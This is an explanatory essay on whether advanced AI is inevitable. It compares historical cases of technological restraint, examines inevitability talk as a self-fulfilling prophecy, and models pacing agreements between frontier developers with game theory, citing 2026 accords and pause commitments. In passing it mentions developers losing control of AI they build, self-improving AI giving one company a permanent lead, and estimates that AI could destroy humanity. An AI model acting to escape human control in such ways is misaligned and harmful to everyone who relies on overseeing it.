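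The third study concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. This takes about two months, while in an ordinary trial researchers must wait for volunteers to catch the disease naturally. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials for COVID-19, but researchers ran one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

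AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster trials would have brought vaccines forward by two months, which would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives in the United States. A much riskier plan, in which volunteers would have met infected people as early as March 2020, might have saved six months. These estimates assume that the pandemic's damage was spread evenly over 25 months. When AI Impacts instead compared deaths before and after vaccines became available, it estimated that the two months would have saved 20,000 lives. It considers both figures too low.

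The people who held back from challenge trials were mostly members of ethics review boards, which Congress created in 1974. A board takes the blame if it approves a trial that goes wrong but gets little credit for one that goes well, so its members have good reason to be cautious. Pfizer and Moderna could each have made billions of dollars by launching two months earlier, but they couldn't overrule the boards. Still, the boards have approved challenge trials for dozens of other diseases, and in this case they delayed a technology that people eventually used.

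AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have collected these benefits. That seems right for geoengineering and for most of the lives nuclear power would save, but it is less convincing for Pfizer and Moderna.

### Cloning, edited babies and a pause in genetics

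After researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Bill Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps. In February 2001, *Wired* magazine predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months. Twenty-five years later, nobody has produced a credible example of a human clone.

In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf attributes this to how laboratories work. A secret project would need a whole research team to lie to its ethics board and falsify its records. Everyone on the team would risk their career on an experiment that would probably fail, since cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A ban can therefore succeed without stopping every determined individual, as long as the research needs many people with something to lose.

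Editing the genes of human embryos needed fewer people. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Garrison Lovely, writing in The Guardian in July 2025, counts the case among humanity's successes at restraining technology. Grace adds that, without any explicit agreement, many countries have held back from genetically altering people, even though she thinks it would make those countries more competitive.

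The punishment came after the girls were born, though. One breach is a good record if a technology's harm grows with the number of people who use it, but it would be a terrible one for AI if a single system could cause a catastrophe.

In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had assessed the dangers. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safety guidelines, which still ruled out some experiments. The general moratorium lasted about seven months, did little harm to the field, and didn't prevent genetic engineering from becoming an industry. It is evidence that scientists can agree to a short delay when they expect to resume their experiments.

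### Where restraint failed

The atomic bomb is the most serious counterexample. Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test than nuclear power because no conventional weapon comes close to them. Early in the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for scientists to withhold nuclear research that could have helped Germany. The United States built the bomb anyway, and nine countries now have one.

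Maas cites a more hopeful figure in Verfassungsblog, that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Those decisions surely made the world safer, but they didn't stop the technology. Once one government had the bomb, each later refusal affected only who else would have it. Likewise, a single developer can advance the frontier of AI while all the others hold back, though the advance will come later if that developer starts from behind.

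The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then cheated outright, secretly expanding the kind of programme it had promised to end. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

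Barnett and colleagues also cite two failed attempts to keep a technology from spreading. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad and other countries built their own industries. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a back door into encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

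Britain tried to keep its machines from others while using them itself, and American officials tried to do the same with encryption. This is different from restraint, and often harder, because an existing design can be copied. The two cases are good evidence that export bans fail to contain a technology, but weak evidence about whether people can decline to create one in the first place.

### Four conditions compared

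The outcome of each case might depend on how large an advantage the technology offered, how soon it would bring that advantage, whether anything else could serve the same purpose, and how easily others could detect cheating. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Case | What happened | Size of advantage | Speed of payoff | Substitutes | Detecting cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | No country has tried it | Huge for the world, moderate for one country | Months to years | Cutting emissions, at higher cost | Easy |
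| Nuclear power | Some countries refused it for decades | Moderate | Years | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Easy |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Delay of about two to six months | Huge | Months | Ordinary trials, which are slower | Easy |
| Human cloning | Restraint has held since the 1990s | Small | Decades | Other ways of having children | Hard |
| Germline editing | Restraint has held, apart from one known breach | Small now, perhaps large later | Decades | Embryo screening, for many diseases | Hard |
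| Recombinant DNA | Seven-month pause, then guidelines | Large | Years | Few | Fairly hard |
| Penicillin | Eleven years of neglect | Huge | A few years | Few | No ban to break |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, most programmes ended | Decisive | Immediate once built | Few, apart from an ally's protection | Fairly easy |
| Soviet biological weapons | Secret breach for about twenty years | Uncertain | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons | Hard |
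| British machinery ban | Smugglers defeated it | Large | Years | Few | Hard |
| US encryption controls | Collapsed within five years | Large | Immediate | Weaker encryption | Hard |

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can do without a technology only if a substitute works about as well for a similar price, or if the benefits arrive slowly. The record of permanent refusals mostly supports this. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal, and countries that banned cloning lost nothing they would have noticed within a generation. None of these cases involved people refusing for decades a technology that offered them a huge, quick and irreplaceable advantage.

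The argument is much weaker for technologies that were delayed. Challenge trials promised an enormous benefit within months, and the boards resisted them even though the only substitute, the ordinary trial, was too slow. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted far longer, about three decades, but it is a less clear example because doctors could treat the infection with antibiotics.

Substitutes don't guarantee restraint either. The Soviet Union had a vast nuclear arsenal and little obvious need for biological weapons, but it developed them in secret when nobody could check. Cheating on human cloning would also be hard to detect, yet restraint has held there, presumably because so few people badly want a clone. Detection seems to matter most when a government has a strong reason to cheat.

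The comparison also leaves out who makes the decision. Ethics board members don't share in a drug company's profits, and nuclear regulators don't profit from the reactors they approve. Restraint is easier when the people who can block a technology gain little from approving it. In AI, the companies that decide whether to train the next model also expect to sell it.

### Did the technology work at all?

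Some technologies on these lists may have failed because they weren't any good. President John F. Kennedy cancelled America's nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961 after nearly fifteen years and about $1 billion had produced little prospect of a useful plane. Maas suggests that electric cars lost their early popularity because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. The wish to tour is a plausible reason, but it partly reflects the limited range of the electric cars' batteries. He also includes a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended in the early 1990s, moving the money to more practical computing. DARPA gave up little by ending it, because nobody at the time knew how to build such a machine.

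Human cloning is harder to classify. Lovely writes that it has been technically possible for over a decade, but Karpf emphasises how difficult it proved to be. If Karpf is right, the bans only partly explain why it has not been done.

Maas also warns that when a government gives up a technology because of its risks, people later tend to assume, mistakenly, that it would never have worked. Restraint can also keep a technology from improving. Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but researchers can't show this without the experiments that opponents block. Nuclear reactors initially became cheaper as companies built more of them, but AI Impacts argues that from about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

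The objection therefore removes some cases and weakens others, but it doesn't refute the whole record. Challenge trials had worked for other diseases before COVID-19, and France was running reactors successfully while Italy was closing its own.

Nuclear power also suggests how slow adoption could delay invention. If companies improve AI mainly by selling it and watching how customers use it, limits on its use would slow progress at the frontier. AI Impacts is very unsure how far this applies, because developers may be able to build more dangerous systems with hardly any deployment.

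### How AI compares

Advanced AI fails two of the four conditions that favour restraint and partly meets the other two. Its expected advantage is very large, and developers can sell each model while they work on the next. Maas observes that restraint came more easily when a technology needed a long programme of work before it yielded a profitable product, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers all of these features weaker or absent in AI.

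Whether advanced AI has a substitute depends on how long the restraint lasts. Nothing else could do virtually any job, so a permanent ban would mean giving up something irreplaceable. But a company that postpones its next model can keep selling its current one, which may be a tolerable substitute for a year or so.

How easily inspectors could detect advanced AI development depends on how much equipment it requires. Building a nuclear plant in secret is close to impossible, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. As long as training needs enormous data centres, inspectors would at least know which buildings to visit. They would lose that advantage if training came to need only ordinary computers.

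Grace argues that the advantage is smaller than it looks, because a technology that may kill its owner is worth less to them. She illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If both build, neither takes anything. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

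Suppose instead that any building carries a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both players 10 units. If the rival holds back, the expected payoff from building is:

−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p

If the rival holds back, a player who also holds back gets zero, so building is worthwhile only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the rival builds, a player can expect −1 − 10*p* from building and −10 from holding back, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Grace works through the case of 50 per cent, in which each player does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start.

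The result depends heavily on how bad the disaster is. If each player loses 100 units instead of 10, building AI while a rival holds back stops being worthwhile once the risk of disaster reaches about 8 per cent. Grace notes that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, so on those assumptions the choice would be close. She stresses that the numbers in the model are invented. A company that thinks disaster very unlikely will keep racing even if it is mistaken.

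### How far the cases can be trusted

AI Impacts and Maas both found these cases by looking for restraint, not by sampling at random. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes researchers brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then picking a promising candidate. Neither AI Impacts nor Maas counted the tempting technologies that people went ahead and built. Maas's 160 candidates would be 80% of the total if there had been 200 temptations, but less than 1% if there had been 20,000, so we can't use his list to estimate the odds that restraint will succeed with AI.

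The historical record is itself biased in the other direction, because failed arms control leaves visible weapons, while a weapon nobody built is barely recorded, if at all. Barnett and colleagues also selected their examples, and mostly chose failures. The cases can show that people have sometimes knowingly given up or postponed large benefits, which is enough to refute a claim that they never do.

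Several of the successes may yet turn into delays. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that advocates increasingly present geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy now that temperatures have spent months above the 1.5-degree threshold. More than forty experts warned in September 2025 that it was extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous, but other scientists are warming to the idea, according to Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*

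Nuclear power is under similar pressure, partly because of AI. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) criticise efforts to weaken nuclear regulation for AI's benefit. They report that AI companies hope to obtain five to fifty gigawatts of additional power from nuclear energy by 2028.

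## The case that the talk of inevitability helps to bring AI about

People who want more nuclear power often cite the electricity that AI data centres are forecast to need. If power stations are built for that reason, new data centres become easier to supply, and the forecast becomes more likely to prove right. The Green Web Foundation, in *Adoption, hype, refusal and resistance*, gives this as an example of hype leading to decisions that make it come true.

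The sociologist Robert Merton, who collected cases of multiple discovery, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Critics of the AI industry think calling AI inevitable similarly helps to bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

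The critics rarely set out the whole mechanism in one place, but their arguments fit together as five steps:

1. Executives and researchers say that AGI is coming, and other people start to expect it.
2. Investors supply money and engineers take jobs because they expect it.
3. Companies and governments see their rivals investing and fear falling behind.
4. Lawmakers regulate AI less, because they think nobody can stop it or because they fear a rival country.
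5. Development speeds up, which makes the original forecast more believable.

### From expectation to investment

Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a field older than the current AI boom, argue that promising a technology attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies this idea to two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

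Barkett found four moves in both essays. Each author distances himself from hype and then makes sweeping predictions. He presents AGI as the next stage of human progress. He admits risks but doesn't let them change his conclusion. He also makes companies like his own seem indispensable while hardly mentioning them. Altman, for example, sums up the technical history as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the companies that bet on deep learning and the investors who paid for it.

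The evidence is better for Altman than for Amodei. Barkett thinks Amodei makes the claim most directly in a passage saying that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That is a hedged claim about politics, in which AI only speeds up the trend. Amodei did call the transition to powerful AI inevitable, but in a different essay, in January 2026.

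Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can't show whether audiences believed the essays. Investors may have responded to the products instead, and rapid progress may have caused the confident talk rather than the other way round.

Governments make similar promises. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments portrayed AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this creates a "lock-in", because governments then want a return on their investment and have to deliver on their promises. This is a plausible interpretation of the documents, but it doesn't measure what governments would otherwise have spent.

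A bank can fail purely because people believe it will, but expectation and money can't produce AI without methods that work, as DARPA found when it tried to build "machines that think".

### Fear of falling behind

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, compare people who expect AI to transform society with people who doubt it. They conclude that the two sides disagree mostly about historical and philosophical questions, such as whether past exponential growth will continue, and that technical expertise can't settle the dispute. They argue that believers who expect a large reward for being first will stop at nothing to get there, and that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

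They argue this from concepts and didn't measure it. Katja Grace's game about building weapons helps to show when such a belief would matter. With a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that costs each player 100 units, the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −2 | −11 |
| Hold back | 0 | −19 |
| Gain from building | −2 | +8 |

A player should build if the chance that the rival will build is above 20 per cent, so a player who puts that chance at 10 per cent will hold back and one who puts it at 30 per cent will build. Talk can therefore start a race just by making a rival's participation seem somewhat more likely, even if it convinces no one that AI is inevitable.

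If the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, however, building is the better choice whether or not the rival builds, so talk about the rival does not change the decision. Researchers' estimates of the risk span both figures, so whether the talk matters may depend on how dangerous developers think AI is.

The atomic bomb is the best historical example of the effect of this fear. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin D. Roosevelt that a new type of extremely powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany was showing interest in uranium. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, and Einstein later regretted signing it. Technology and Society points out that Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, so the Americans faced little competition from the country they feared.

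But Einstein warned that the bomb was possible and that an enemy might want it, not that it was inevitable. The case is good evidence that fear of a rival can speed up a technology, but it suggests that the fear would persist even if people stopped calling the technology inevitable.

### From inevitability to weaker regulation

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about fifteen hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies need to build it to protect the country's values and interests.

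William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators at the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can obtain the algorithms. Senator Cory Booker had said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back, so he can't have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. Senators may have believed that AI was inevitable before the industry told them so.

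The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, dismissed a pause at the second hearing. Two of the witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for one. "I don't think it's going to happen", Blumenthal said, and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. It is strange for a senator to treat the lack of rules as a given, since Congress can write them and was partly responsible for their absence.

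In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licences for companies developing the most advanced models. Leach therefore goes too far in concluding that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to think legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI wouldn't happen. Blumenthal could believe that nobody would pause AI and still want to regulate it.

Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as inevitable, but also as so fragile that heavy regulation could make it stagnate. Somebody may consistently think that the world will certainly get advanced AI but that the United States could easily lose its lead, which Dally urged senators to preserve. Regulation would then change who builds AI, and perhaps when, but not whether anyone does. Witnesses who blur the two claims can still mislead, because a law could achieve something even if it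 made one country lose its lead.

The French and German cases are also evidence against the idea that belief in inevitability simply leads to less regulation. Both countries described AI as inevitable in their policy documents, yet both are subject to the European Union's AI Act, which places stricter duties on high-risk uses. Perhaps belief in inevitability only discourages laws that would slow development, and leaves governments willing to regulate use. At the Senate hearings, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for rules of this kind, covering particular uses of AI but not the technology itself.

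Lobbying may explain weak regulation better than talk of inevitability does, since executives who can talk to the president don't need to convince the public that AI is unstoppable. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled a ceremony for signing an executive order on AI. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others had reportedly warned him about the regulations, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*.

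Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that nobody is sure how ideas about AI reach policymakers, and they suggest interviewing the people involved. Without such interviews, the evidence that the talk weakens regulation comes mainly from public statements. The final step in the argument, that more money and fewer rules speed up development, is plausible, but none of these authors estimates how many months of progress the talk itself has added.

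### A claim can be useful and true

In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 says technology billionaires constantly call AI inevitable because they need to raise billions for a technology whose uses don't exist yet. That may well be their motive, and it is a reason to check their forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

People with no AI to sell make similar forecasts. Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, expects catastrophe unless governments step in. Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, believes that free markets and technology are the only route to prosperity. DAIR, which studies AI's harms to marginalised people,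 expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

"Determinism" is too strong a word here, because predicting that something will happen unless people intervene is different from saying that nobody can stop it. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for AI, which would be pointless if nobody could stop it. The comparison does show that people expect powerful forces to drive AI forward even when they would gain nothing from saying so.

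A self-fulfilling claim is a harder case than the umbrella seller's forecast, which doesn't change the weather. The rumour about Merton's bank came true only because people believed it. If AI is inevitable in the same way, the claim could be accurate today and people could still make it false.

Recognising that the prophecy is self-fulfilling isn't enough to stop it, however. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound should still withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to. Similarly, a company that thinks the race is irrational may keep racing until it has reason to think its rivals will stop. But only a few decision-makers would need to be persuaded. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti asks how something inevitable can be so centralised, when only two countries and a handful of companies are in the race.

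### Why recruit for the inevitable?

If advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, it seems odd to work so hard at hiring people to build it. The founders of Mechanize are clearly open to this objection. They argue that the future of AI is already written, but one of them, Tamay Besiroglu, has also said they want a fully automated economy and want to "make that happen as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced the company, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor. That accusation makes little sense if his choice of job couldn't affect anything.

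One company can affect who builds AI without affecting whether anyone does. Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable* reports that people inside AI companies often reason that if they don't build AGI, someone less responsible will. This reasoning is consistent with believing that AI is inevitable, and it could even be a good reason to join a company that really is more careful than its rivals. But it also gives every company that considers itself careful a reason to enter the race, and each new entrant gives the others more to fear.

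The answer works less well for Besiroglu's remark, which is about speed. If a hundred engineers would bring advanced AI forward by three months by joining a company, their refusal would delay it by three months. If other engineers would take their places, neither joining nor refusing would change when it arrives. A recruiter can consistently say that AI is coming regardless, but he can't also tell the same engineers that joining would hasten it and refusing wouldn't delay it.

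Mechanize's founders don't outright contradict themselves, because they concede that people can delay a technology. But that makes their recruiting evidence against the strictest version of the inevitability claim, which is that nobody's choices affect even when a technology arrives.

### The AI Resist List

The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, has tried to weaken the prophecy by publicising people who don't act on it. In May 2026 she and a group of researchers and journalists launched the AI Resist List, a public database with roughly thirty examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", according to the announcement quoted in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026). DAIR supported the project, although Oldenburg and Papyshev had counted DAIR among the determinists a year earlier. The list's creators write that a tiny elite shaped AI's current path through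 thousands of subjective decisions (quoted in Rec League, *The AI Resist List*).

*The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes many of the cases of resistance. A Japanese union asked a labour commission to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helped set wages, and won concessions in a settlement. Residents of Quilicura, in Chile, posed as a chatbot for twelve hours and answered 25,000 questions from 68 countries, to make users think about what they were giving up by relying on AI. In New Mexico, community members sued over their county's approval of a huge data centre planned for OpenAI's Stargate project.

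These cases show that people can affect how companies use AI and where they build, but most have little bearing on the development of frontier models. Neither IBM's concessions in Japan nor the day of human chatbots delayed the next model. The list is selective, so we can't tell from it how often resistance succeeds, and Molnar, whose research group helped compile it, doesn't claim that resistance always succeeds.

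Data centres are the exception, because developers need them to train new models. Hao told Democracy Now! that protests stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centres in 2025. If her figure is right, local opposition can obstruct the industry on a large scale even while its leaders call AI unstoppable. But a stalled project may resume, or its owner may build somewhere else, so the dollar figure doesn't measure how much the protests delayed frontier AI development.

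## Whether governments and developers can slow AI on purpose

The companies that train frontier models could slow AI much more directly than protesters, who can stall a data centre, and several of the companies' leaders say they want to. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Eleven weeks later OpenAI said it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

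Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, by agreement or by law. At the end of November 2026, the leading developers still had no common limit. Game theory helps explain how companies can all want a limit and still fail to get one.

### Why companies that want to slow down may race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic argument.

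In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by racing while its rival holds back:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer slowing together, which gives each 3, to racing together, which gives each 1. But if B slows, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B races for the same reason.

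Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a company that rushes is likely to lose control of what it builds. This makes it an assurance game:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company now does best by copying the other. If both slow down, neither has a reason to start racing, but if both are racing, neither has a reason to stop. Let q be the probability that B slows. A should slow if:

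3q > 2q + (1 − q), which means q > 1/2

In the assurance game, an inspector can solve the problem by proving to each company that the other has slowed down, which raises q towards 1. This doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because even if A is certain that B has slowed down, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word.

The prisoner's dilemma therefore also needs a penalty, which must be greater than 2 to cancel the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, the penalty must exceed 2/d. It must be above 4 if they catch half of all cheats and above 20 if they catch one in ten, so poor verification makes penalties harder to design as well.

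Rivals can sometimes punish cheating themselves by going back to racing once they catch it. This works when companies expect to compete for a long time and value the future. It works badly if a few months of cheating could give one company a permanent lead, which people fear could happen with AI that improves itself.

Assurance is harder with more companies. If A has seven rivals and each is 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all seven slow down is only 48 per cent. A company that won't slow unless everyone does would keep racing, even though it thinks each rival is very likely to slow down.

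Katja Grace's weapon-building game is a prisoner's dilemma when disaster is unlikely and an assurance game when disaster is likely enough. Two executives who differ only in how likely they think disaster is may therefore disagree about whether inspections would be enough to slow AI.

### From the 2023 letter to the White House accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that governments would impose if companies didn't act quickly. No leading company paused, and no government required one to. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced xAI four months later. Amodei, who saw little point in a pause at that stage, compares studying the models of 2023 to studying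 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Slowing down alone gives the worst payoff in both games above, so the change doesn't show which game Anthropic thought it was in.

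Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, dismisses this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is unfair if the companies are in an assurance game, where a sensible company should make a conditional offer. But an insincere company could make the same offer without giving anything up, so outsiders can't learn much from it.

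In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. This was a more modest request than the one in 2023, because it was only for the ability to slow down later.

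Amodei went further in September with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

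Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law, which is meant to protect customers from cartels, generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so it may also stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call, and OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. He implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

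On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, and none of those measures limits how quickly a company may improve its models. An auditor could still help, because companies need some way to check each other before they can agree on a limit.

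### Are the companies in an assurance game?

Most public statements by executives fit the assurance game. OpenAI said in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. According to Axios, Pachocki had already written that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes.

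But a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rivals slow down, so it has reason to praise restraint. Lobbying is better evidence than praise, since it costs money and can change the rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI might have had good objections to those bills, but a company that only wants assurance about its rivals should usually welcome a law that requires them all to be audited.

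The companies have also slowed down without any assurance. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. Either they valued safety enough to accept the disadvantage, or slowing alone hurt them less than it hurts players in the games. Tech Trenches suspects the second explanation is true of Anthropic. The company released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so it still had new products to sell. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it announced the postponement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day and may have caused much of the rise.

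In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi repeats a question that the writer Scott Alexander put to Amodei, which was whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone relevant took part. If he would, the obstacle is a lack of trust and enforcement, but if he wouldn't, no verification scheme could persuade him to accept one. Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because he thinks AI has great benefits and can be safe. Those last two reasons would still apply if every country stopped.

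### Evaluators, thresholds and waiting periods

Verification is the part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest, but it already has problems. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, largely because both have intellectual property to protect. Verifying a slowdown requires seeing a company's research, which is what rivals would most like to steal.

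Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its pretraining run or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that the delay was real, but Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

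On 30 November OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. OpenAI's Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them with internal code.

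As it stands, the proposal would not be enough in either game. Companies in an assurance game could probably fix the proposal by agreeing on a common test and letting an outsider run the test. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also need someone with the power to punish.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law for frontier companies under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training, release or internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not cross without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

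Alaga and Schuett proposed a similar idea several years ago in *Coordinated pausing*. When one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company and the others would all pause the relevant research until they had adequate precautions. The scheme could be voluntary, or rest on a contract, a shared auditor or a law. The company that found the danger would not lose ground to its rivals, because they would have to stop too. But a company might avoid looking for capabilities that would stop everyone's work.

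Amodei's law would also include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop future frontier models. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days and exempts safety research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
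|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

According to the same model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A two-week rule applied to every new AI model gains more time because AI now does much of the research.

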